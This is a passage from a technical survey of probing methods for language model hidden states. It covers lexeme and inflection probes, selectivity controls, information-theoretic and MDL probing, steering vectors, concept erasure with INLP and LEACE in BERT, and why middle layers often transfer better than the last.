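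Inflection is much easier to identify than the lexeme. Always answering "singular" would be right for 36 per cent of the English words, whereas no single lexeme is nearly as common. Most English forms can also be identified as singular, past tense and so on without any context, so accuracy was already above 0.9 at the start of most models, and later layers could improve little on that. Li and Subramani didn't separately test ambiguous forms such as "walk", which can be an infinitive or a present tense. Those forms would better show whether a layer uses context.

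The high averages also hide weaker results on rare forms. Comparatives and superlatives together make up 1.3 per cent of the English words. Averaged over the layers, the linear probe identified only 76 per cent of superlatives in BERT-base and 69 per cent in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### What the lexeme probe may have memorised

For inflection, selectivity was mostly 0.4 to 0.6, so memorising words can't account for the probes' accuracy in most layers, though it can at the very start. At 0 per cent depth, the MLP on Pythia 6.9B scored 0.94 on inflection and about 0.97 on the control task, so selectivity was just below zero. By the last layer, inflection accuracy was 0.96 and control accuracy had fallen to 0.51. Selectivity rose by nearly half a point, almost entirely because the control task's arbitrary labels became harder to learn.

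Li and Subramani describe selectivity for lexemes as near zero in every language and conclude that lexeme prediction relies entirely on memorising. In their tables, linear selectivity is almost exactly zero in Chinese but mostly between 0.10 and 0.18 in English. Even in English, the probes learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real lexemes, so the probes' accuracy on lexemes is weak evidence that a layer groups "walk" with "walked". The layer may only keep the two forms distinct, which lets the probe learn separately that each belongs to "walk".

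But the control is harsh for this task, because a lexeme almost identifies the word form. The Chinese data have 11,237 forms and 11,184 lexemes, so giving each form a random lexeme does little more than rename the classes, and selectivity could hardly differ from zero. In Russian, which has almost three forms per lexeme, selectivity reached 0.22. The number of forms per lexeme can't be the whole explanation, because Turkish has slightly more than Russian, and linear selectivity in the Qwen2.5 models was still close to zero there.

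The number of classes also matters. With thousands of lexemes, many appear only a few times in the training data, so a probe can learn little about them that generalizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but notes that a low score doesn't show whether the probe used the intended property or something else. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on arbitrary part-of-speech labels. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other test had ranked it as the one that learned least by itself. The researchers questioned whether random labels can measure the probe alone.

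The results support the narrower claim that individual words become harder for these probes to recognise in later layers, but they don't show that early layers organise words by lexeme. The control task is itself a test of word identity, because learning arbitrary labels requires recognising words, and scores on it also fell with depth.

### Can a later layer contain less information?

It is tempting to describe the falling lexeme scores as a loss of information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that under a mild assumption, no such loss occurs. Let S be a sentence, R the hidden states a model computes from it, and T the label that a probe predicts. Their argument has four steps:

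1. The amount of information R contains about T is their mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R.
2. The model computes R from S alone. By the data-processing inequality, a computation can't add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. Assume that different sentences never produce exactly the same hidden states. It is then possible in principle to work out S from R, so the same inequality applies in reverse: I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
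4. The two amounts are therefore equal. The hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

The assumption is plausible because hidden states are long lists of numbers that can differ by tiny amounts, so two sentences are very unlikely to have exactly the same hidden states. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't account for the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If the assumption holds at every layer, the first and last layers contain the same information about lexemes, no matter how much their probe scores differ.

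This also undermines the case for simple probes. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a more accurate probe always gives a better estimate, so researchers should use the best one they can train. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, because it is part of knowing a language. They also point out that the ideal solution to a control task would be a lookup table that returns the training label for every word it has seen and the most common label for any other. And a perfect probe would measure only how much information the sentence contains about the label, which doesn't depend on BERT.

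Pimentel and colleagues trained large probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared them with probes on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory, BERT's hidden states must contain at least as much information about part of speech as these vectors. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages, with a gain of 4.4 per cent in English, and lower in the other six. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these lower estimates to the difficulty of training a good enough probe on limited data. So even their best probes partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

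The usual reply to the objection is that information can be present but hard to use. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but someone without the key can't use it. Similarly, a model's later layers have limited computation for using what earlier layers pass on. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a hidden state could make information easier to extract, and they called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but didn't attempt one.

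### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such measure. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, the cost is

code length = −Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

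where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. But Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of giving it to him.

In the first method, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, using fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. In the second, called the online code, she sends only the labels. She sends the first 0.1 per cent without a probe, which takes about 5.5 bits per label with 45 possible tags. She and the receiver then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses hers to send the next 0.1 per cent using fewer bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue with larger and larger batches. If a layer makes the labels easy to extract, the probe becomes accurate after a few batches and the total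 number of bits stays small.

Voita and Titov applied both methods to ELMo, using the part-of-speech and control tasks from Hewitt and Liang. The first method gave these results, with code lengths in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Tag accuracy | Control accuracy | Code length, tags | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

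At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary labels than on the real tags, but the arbitrary labels took over 60 per cent more bits to encode, and the probe had to become much more complicated to learn them. Code length was also more stable. Changing only the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

The two corrections also rank the layers in the table differently. Layer 2 has the higher selectivity, while layer 1 has the shorter code for the real tags. Selectivity rises when a layer makes individual words harder to recognise, even if the tags are no easier to extract, so code length seems more relevant for choosing a layer to tag words with. The compression scores that Fayyaz and colleagues used to compare BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA express code length as a ratio.

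Description length depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data as well as on the layer. It measures how much work a particular kind of probe needs to do, which Pimentel and colleagues' theorem doesn't address, so it doesn't refute the theorem. In the right-hand column, the description length for arbitrary word labels more than doubles from ELMo's embeddings to its top layer. This fits the lexeme results, in which Li and Subramani found a decline in word recognition in transformers.

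### Middle layers dominated by one direction

Li and Subramani also measured how the hidden states at each layer spread out. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. They counted how many of these directions it took to account for 90 per cent of the total variance.

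| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| GPT-2 XL | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 835 | 1 | 452 |

In the last three models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the middle layers, and hundreds of others become important again by the final layer. The paper's text also includes OLMo 2 in this group, but its table lists 2,279 directions for that model's middle layer.

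A likely cause of such a collapse is outlier activations, a few numbers in a hidden state that are far larger than the rest. Suppose 767 of the 768 numbers in a hidden state vary independently with a variance of 1, and the last has a variance of 100,000. That one number then accounts for over 99 per cent of the total variance, but it doesn't reduce the information in the other 767. A linear probe can give the outlier a tiny weight and read the rest. Pythia's results fit this explanation, since the MLP still predicted inflection with an accuracy of 0.97 and lexemes with an accuracy of 0.82 at the middle layer. The layer can therefore hold much more than one number's worth of information despite the collapse, though cosine similarity could mostly reflect the outlier.

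The researchers then tested whether they could change a word's inflection in its hidden state. They used steering vectors, which other researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. To make a word look like a past tense, for example, they added

s = μ(past) − λ × (average of μ for the other inflections)

where μ is the mean hidden state for an inflection at that layer. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the ridge regression.) They steered 1,000 test words and measured how much the MLP probe's probabilities changed and how often its prediction flipped. In most models, both measures stayed above 0.95 at every layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, they dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 at about 10 per cent depth and then recovered. Probes could still read inflection in that part of the network. A quarter of the way through Qwen2.5 1.5B, the MLP's accuracy was 0.96.

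Li and Subramani attribute the drop to the collapse in dimension, but the evidence for this is weak. Adding a modest vector may have little effect if an outlier dominates the probe's input. However, the drop comes near the start of the network, not in the middle, and they report no similar drop in GPT-2 or Pythia, whose middle layers collapse just as completely. Elsewhere in the paper, they predict the opposite, that a layer with few dominant directions should be easier to steer.

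The success of the steering is also hard to interpret, because Li and Subramani measured it with a probe. They changed a hidden state and gave it to a classifier trained on hidden states from the same layer. No later layer processed the change, and the model produced no text. A vector built from the difference between inflections should change such a classifier's prediction almost by design. Li and Subramani also tried values of λ up to 100, at which the vector mostly points away from the average hidden state of all words, and a probe may change its prediction just because it wasn't trained on anything similar. They acknowledge that they didn't test the model's output, so a model steered towards the past tense in this way might still write "walks".

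### Token identity in newer models

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026), which Subramani co-authored, followed word identity through more recent models. It tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings, the larger of which has 12 billion parameters. A linear probe had to identify the token at each position from its hidden state. The probe mapped the hidden state to a new vector and chose the token whose entry in the model's own embedding table was most similar to that vector. Because the probe only has to recover the token, it avoids the problem of grouping different forms of a word into lexemes.

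Token identity was very easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Readability partly recovered after that, then declined again near the output. So depth doesn't steadily remove word identity, although the summary of the 25-model study suggests it does. That study's results include a similar dip in Gemma 2 2B, where lexeme accuracy was 0.73 halfway through the model, 0.81 at three quarters and 0.51 at the end.

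Word identity may last so long partly because each layer adds to the residual stream. Li and Subramani also probed each layer's attention output separately from the residual stream. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 on the attention outputs but stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 on the residual stream. Much of the word identity in the residual stream at those layers may be left over from the embedding and the earliest layers.

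Shared words can also make hidden states more similar at layers where a probe struggles to identify those words. Rizwan and colleagues took sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a misleading sentence that reused most of the original's words but meant something else. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors or by its last token vector, and checked whether the original was closer to the paraphrase than to the misleading sentence. Errors caused by shared words occurred throughout the network and were most common around the middle, where token identity was hardest to read. The text-embedding models made almost no errors when the misleading sentence changed only a name, but many when it changed a colour or swapped who did what to whom.

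The same weakness affects tools built on hidden states. BERTScore, a common metric for judging summaries, compares texts using the hidden states of their tokens. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on real summaries and on decoys that reused the right words without summarising the document. In 64 per cent of cases, the decoy scored at least as high as the real summary.

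## Erasing part of speech and entity type from BERT

Part of speech and entity type can be decoded from BERT's hidden states. Researchers test whether BERT also uses them to predict words by erasing them and checking whether its predictions get worse.

### Learning what the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose an answer. Probes on these models still identified the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing would get 50. Probes on models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 80 to 83.

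Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. None of these models was a transformer, but something similar could easily happen in one, because the residual stream can keep what the early layers add even if no later layer uses it.

### Removing one direction at a time

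Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested what BERT uses by erasing six properties from its hidden states. Their eraser was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Null It Out*, mainly to remove gender bias from word vectors. For a property with two labels, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. Its weights point in one direction. Let w be the vector of length 1 in that direction.
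2. Multiply every hidden state h by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This gives h − (w·h)w, which is h without its component along w. The classifier now gives every token the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected hidden states, remove its direction too, and repeat. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new classifier came within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.

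Suppose two nouns have the hidden states (2, 3) and (2, −1), and two verbs have (−2, 1) and (−2, −3). Elazar and colleagues used support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. On these four words, the classifier would use only the first number, so w = (1, 0), and P sets the first number to zero. The nouns become (0, 3) and (0, −1), and the verbs become (0, 1) and (0, −3). A second classifier can still get three of the four words right by labelling a word a noun if its second number is above 2. The second round therefore removes w = (0, 1), and all four words end up at (0, 0), which erases their part of speech along with everything else the hidden states encoded.

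BERT-base has 768 dimensions instead of two, so it can lose more directions before this happens. But a classifier for a property with 41 labels has 41 directions, and INLP removes all of them in each round.

### Word prediction after erasure

Elazar and colleagues first erased each property from BERT-base's final-layer representations, then passed the altered representations to the part of the model that predicts words. They masked no words in this version of the experiment, so BERT only had to reproduce each word already in its input. Without any erasure, it did so 94 per cent of the time.

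Any large change to a hidden state might lower this score, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions. The second attached the correct label to each erased hidden state as 32 extra numbers and retrained the output layer. If the erasure removed only the label, this should restore BERT's accuracy. The paper calls the second control selectivity, but it is unrelated to the probe measure of that name.

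| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words right after erasure | After random removal | With the label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Entity label | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
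| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

All figures except the number of directions are percentages. Some restored scores exceed 94 because the extra training added three to four points even when the researchers hadn't erased anything.

Erasing entity labels lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 1.4 for random removal. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random removal. BERT therefore seems to use both properties, or something closely tied to them. A probe finds phrase boundaries with about 85 per cent accuracy, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction, which makes them the clearest case of a property that is decodable but unused at this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier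 layers.

They also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance (p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence, because there were only six properties and raw accuracy is misleading for some of them. For example, labelling every word "not a name" would be 86 per cent accurate on entity labels. If we instead rank the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the same table gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction (p is about 0.07). That figure isn't reliable either, because erasing properties with more labels also removed more directions.

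Reproducing a visible word is an odd test of what BERT uses to predict words, so the researchers repeated the experiment with each target word masked. BERT then predicted 57 to 58 per cent of the words correctly. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy to 33.3 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 54.6 per cent. Erasing entity labels lowered it to 48.4 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent for random removal.

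The errors on masked words were largely what we would expect if BERT had lost information about part of speech. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" where the masked word was "and", or "say" where it was "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. General damage to the hidden states would be less likely to produce this pattern.

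### 738 directions out of 768

We can learn very little from the dependency result, even though accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent after erasure. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy to 12.3 per cent, so almost all the damage could come from the number of directions removed. Restoring the dependency labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8 per cent, so the erasure had also removed a lot of other information. With masked words, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the space has, and targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7 per cent.

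Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the visible-word experiment and found that random removal lowered accuracy more than INLP did. For dependency labels, accuracy was 4.7 per cent after random removal and 8.7 per cent after INLP. For fine part of speech, it was 4.9 per cent after random removal and 14.6 per cent after INLP. They conclude that INLP can't establish whether BERT uses these two properties.

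The random control was probably harsher than intended. They counted 779 INLP directions for dependency labels, so the control removed 779 random directions, which cover all 768 dimensions of the hidden state and therefore delete it entirely. INLP's directions overlapped. In the masked version, removing a counted 738 directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. The control therefore can't show that dependency labels are unimportant, but the conclusion about INLP still holds.

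### Erasing at earlier layers

For the four properties that required fewer directions, Elazar and colleagues also erased each property at a single layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured a layer's importance by how much more this erasure hurt word prediction than removing random directions at the same layer.

When words were masked, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Entity labels mattered most at layer 4, phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6. Probes would have suggested different layers for part of speech, because they could read it accurately from masked words only near the top of the model.

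When the words were visible, part of speech and entity labels both mattered most at layer 11, where erasing them lowered word prediction by 41 and 31 points, respectively. At some other layers, erasing a property improved word prediction. It is hard to name one layer where BERT uses entity types, because they mattered most at layer 4 when the word was masked and at layer 11 when it was visible.

Later layers often recovered information that had been erased. When the researchers removed part of speech from visible words at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Erasure at higher layers lowered scores by 17 to 46 points. Masked words showed the opposite trend. After erasure at layer 2, probes on all later layers scored only 33 to 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

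Elazar and colleagues do not explain this reversal. One possible reason is that a visible word's hidden state still identifies the word after the erasure, so later layers can recover its part of speech. A masked word's hidden state lacks this information.

These results only partly match the claim that BERT follows the classical pipeline. For visible words, entity labels did matter most in a late layer, but so did part of speech, which the pipeline places early. Both kinds of experiment can be right, because Tenney and colleagues measured where information becomes available to a probe, while erasure measures where the remaining layers need it. Part of speech could be available by layer 2 and still be harmless to erase there, because later layers would rebuild it. But recovery can't be the whole explanation, because no layers follow layer 12 to rebuild what was erased, yet erasing part of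 speech did less damage there than at layer 11 (28 points more than random removal, compared with 41).

### What INLP leaves behind and what it takes

INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to the vectors of male-associated and female-associated words, which a linear classifier could separate perfectly. Afterwards, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85 per cent. BERT's later layers are also non-linear, so they may be able to use information that INLP has missed. The model may therefore use a property even if erasing it with INLP doesn't harm performance.

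INLP can also remove properties that merely correlate with its target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under favourable conditions. For example, one number in a hidden state might encode a person's profession and another their gender, with the gender number alone separating men from women perfectly. If profession also happens to separate the people closest to the boundary, a classifier that maximises the distance to those people will give some weight to profession. The projection then removes a mixture of the two. Further rounds can't undo this, and enough of them can destroy the whole representation.

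Kumar and colleagues explicitly include amnesic probing in their criticism. The restored-label control partly addresses it by suggesting that the loss of part of speech causes most of the damage in the table, but a retrained output layer may also learn to use the labels to make up for other losses. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists imperfect erasure as a problem for causal claims from this method.

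### Making the averages equal

Newer methods need far fewer directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, if and only if every label has the same average hidden state. A linear classifier's average score for nouns equals its score for the average noun hidden state, so if nouns and verbs have the same average hidden state, the classifier can't score one group higher than the other on average.

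In the two-dimensional example, the nouns average (2, 1) and the verbs average (−2, −1). Mean projection removes the direction between these averages, w = (2, 1)/√5. The first noun moves to (−0.8, 1.6) and the second to (0.8, −1.6). The two verbs move to the same two points, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can now separate nouns from verbs. The two nouns still differ from each other, whereas INLP needed two projections for these words and reduced all their vectors to zero.

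LEACE refines this idea by first rescaling the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, then projecting them and reversing the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT-base by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one.

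Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used both newer methods at BERT's final layer, again with visible words. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy after targeted erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without erasure was 94.1.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
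| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Erasing dependency labels with LEACE lowers performance by 7 points, compared with more than 80 with INLP. Erasing fine part of speech still lowers it by 23 points. The effects are much smaller than with INLP but more convincing, because random removal now does almost no harm.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest entity labels or phrase boundaries because they couldn't get the data. They also said the original results for both were unclear and that a retest would be unlikely to change anything. That seems fair for phrase boundaries but not for entity labels, where targeted erasure did 9 points more damage than random removal. LEACE would need to remove at most 18 directions to erase the 19 entity labels, while INLP removed 133, so the true effect of entity type on BERT's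 predictions may be well below 11 points.

Belrose and colleagues also repeated the layer-by-layer test for part of speech with visible words. LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, the same layer where Elazar and colleagues had found the largest effect with INLP. But when Belrose and colleagues ran INLP, its effect was largest at layer 6. They used a different set of labels and a fixed number of rounds, so INLP's results may depend on such details.

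LEACE removes so little that researchers can apply it at every layer at once, which stops later layers from rebuilding the property in linear form. Belrose and colleagues did this with part of speech in decoders of up to 30 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting from word frequencies alone gives a lower error, 2.66, so erasure at every layer of that model probably damaged more than part of speech.

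Equal averages don't guarantee that all information about a property is gone. A non-linear classifier may still recover it, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative when judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples. The paper also discusses SPLINCE, a later method that makes the averages equal while preserving the hidden states' covariance with the labels of a chosen task.

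### Which encoding of singular and plural does BERT use?

Grammatical number is easier to test than part of speech because it should affect one specific prediction. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb must be "goes" because "boy" is singular. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) masked such verbs in Wikipedia sentences and checked whether BERT-base gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. It then used INLP to erase number from the hidden state of either the subject or the masked verb.

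| Layer where they erased number | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, subject (points) | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost, masked verb (points) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point at any of these layers. BERT therefore uses the grammatical number stored at the subject up to about layer 8, and at the verb from about layer 9. At some layers, a property can be decodable at a position without being needed there. By layer 7, a linear probe could decode nearly all the number information from the masked verb, but erasing it there at that layer did not lower performance, presumably because later layers could still get it from other words.

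Most of the information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb indirectly, through other words. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb from attending to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40.

BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a subject did no harm, nor did erasing the noun directions from a masked verb. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs could predict number in either, but erasing its directions had little effect at the verb. The probe had found a real pattern in the hidden states, but BERT mainly uses a different one to choose a verb form.

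Erasing number should at worst reduce BERT to guessing. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, made a stronger prediction: if they reversed the number, BERT should choose the wrong verb. They used INLP to find up to eight directions for number, b(1) to b(k), and changed each hidden state to

h − α × [λ(1)b(1) + … + λ(k)b(k)]

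where λ(j) is the hidden state's component along b(j). Setting α to 1 erases the components, and setting it to 2 reverses their signs. The strongest results came from α = 5, which reverses the components and makes them four times as large. With this change at layer 8, BERT-base went from 91.7 per cent correct to 84.6 per cent incorrect. Changing only the subject's hidden state had a much weaker effect, with 57.5 per cent still correct.

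The change was large, but it didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs, whereas the same edit along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 53 on average. Hao and Linzen got similar results from 25 other BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. All the test sentences had the same structure as "The author that the teacher admires is happy", so BERT may rely on other cues in ordinary text.

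*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared erasing and reversing grammatical number at BERT's final layer. It used separately trained probes to score how completely each method changed number, from 0 to 1. INLP, which erases number, scored 0.33, while a method that used the same classifiers to reverse number scored 1.00. Both left the number of a nearby, irrelevant noun mostly intact. Erasure may have scored low partly because the probes were never trained on hidden states without number. No English sentence would produce such a state, since its subject has to be singular or plural.

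*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own output layer, instead of a probe, to find the change to a hidden state that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". This method beat the earlier ones on the measures that Canby and colleagues introduced, in both Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. But it is better suited to controlling a verb than to finding out how the model chose it, because an edit that raises the score of "are" might not change the model's encoding of the subject's number.

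## Middle layers that outperform the last layer

People who use a language model's hidden states as features for another task usually take them from the last layer, because every layer has contributed to it and the model makes its predictions from it. But hidden states that suit those predictions may suit other tasks less well. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-base's last layer was slightly worse than the one before it for recognising names, and later comparisons found much larger gaps.

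### How well each layer transfers

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes on every layer of six models for more than a dozen tasks. Three of the models were versions of ELMo (two recurrent networks and a transformer), and the others were OpenAI's first GPT model and two sizes of BERT. In the recurrent networks, the first layer transferred best. In the transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. These are some of the results for BERT-large, which has 24 layers:

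| Task | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding short phrases | 14 | 93.6 | 83.3 |
| Named entity recognition | 17 | 84.4 | 74.8 |
| Finding the parts joined by "and" or "or" | 17 | 47.8 | 34.4 |
| Detecting grammatical errors | 19 | 46.5 | 41.3 |
| Linking mentions of the same entity | 21 | 81.1 | 79.4 |

For NER, all the layers from 12 to 20 scored between 83.0 and 84.4, so the choice among them hardly matters. The score then fell by more than nine points over the last four layers. BERT-base lost only two points between its best layer, layer 9, and its last. The GPT model, by contrast, scored highest at its last layer, but that score was only 58.1, partly because the model converts all text to lower case.

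Liu and colleagues suspected that the top layers lose general information because they specialise in the model's training task. To test this, they trained a new output layer on top of each layer of the ELMo models to predict the next and previous words. In the recurrent networks, higher layers generally predicted words better. In the transformer, the top layer was best and the middle layers varied. Across the three models, layers that predicted words better tended to do worse on the other tasks.

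### Thirty-two tasks and every layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison using text embeddings, each of which represents a whole text as one vector. They used 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB): ten on classification, nine on rating how similar two sentences are, six on clustering, four on reranking search results and three on detecting matching pairs. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which updates a running memory as it reads instead of using attention. They also included LLM2Vec, a family of decoders that other researchers had converted to use the words on both sides of each token.

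In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, but this is limited evidence because the last layer was compared with the best of many. If a model had 24 equally good layers whose scores differed only by independent random errors, the last layer would score highest in only about one task in 24. The size of the gains is better evidence, since random errors largely cancel out over 32 tasks. On average, the best layer beat the last by between 2 and 16 percentage points, and it was often around the middle of the network. A gain of 16 points is far too large to be luck, but a gain of 2 points could shrink if researchers chose the layer on one set of tasks and tested it on another.

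### Scoring a layer without labels

Finding the best of these layers still required labelled data and a separate test of each layer. Skean and colleagues therefore also examined seven measures that need only the hidden states. A measure that reliably identified a good layer would remove much of the trial and error.

The central measure is entropy. Let Z be a matrix with one row for each token's hidden state in a text. The eigenvalues of ZZᵀ show how much of the rows' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p(1), p(2) and so on, and then

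entropy = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of directions the hidden states use. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 99 and 1 per cent give 1.06. Low entropy therefore means the tokens' vectors are compressed into few directions. Skean and colleagues call this measure prompt entropy. They also compute dataset entropy, which uses each text's average vector instead of its token vectors, to measure how much the vectors vary between texts.

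A related measure, RankMe, applies the same formula to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The paper states a theorem that this "effective rank" never exceeds the exponential of the entropy, but the inequality seems to be reversed. For example, if the square roots are 2 and 1, the effective rank is 1.89 and the exponential of the entropy is 1.65. The two measures still tend to rise and fall together.

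The hidden states of a text's tokens form a path, and curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps along it. Hidden states at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, make a 90-degree turn, while a straight path has zero curvature. Skean and colleagues associate sharp turns with local details of individual words and a smoother path with features of the whole text.

The remaining three measures test whether a layer's vectors are stable when the text changes slightly, on the intuition that a good embedding should depend on a text's meaning and not on its typing errors. The researchers made two noisy copies of each text by splitting words and adding typing errors, so that "The quick brown fox" might become "The quDUk b rown fox". InfoNCE is the loss on picking out each copy's partner from among the copies of all the other texts. LiDAR compares the distance between copies of the same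 text with the distance between different texts. DiME compares the true pairs of copies with random pairs.

### Can these measures choose a layer?

Skean and colleagues found that all the measures were strongly related to average task performance across the layers of Pythia 410M. They used distance correlation, which detects any kind of relationship between two quantities but not its direction. The result is encouraging but falls well short of a method for choosing layers.

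The measures most strongly related to task performance were DiME, curvature and InfoNCE in Pythia, but LiDAR and dataset entropy in BERT, so someone with a new model wouldn't know which to trust. In Pythia, all the measures except InfoNCE were inversely related to performance. This is puzzling for LiDAR, because layers with higher scores should be more stable, yet they tended to do worse on the tasks. Neighbouring layers also share most of their content, so a model's layers are not independent data points, and any two measures that change smoothly with depth can look strongly related.

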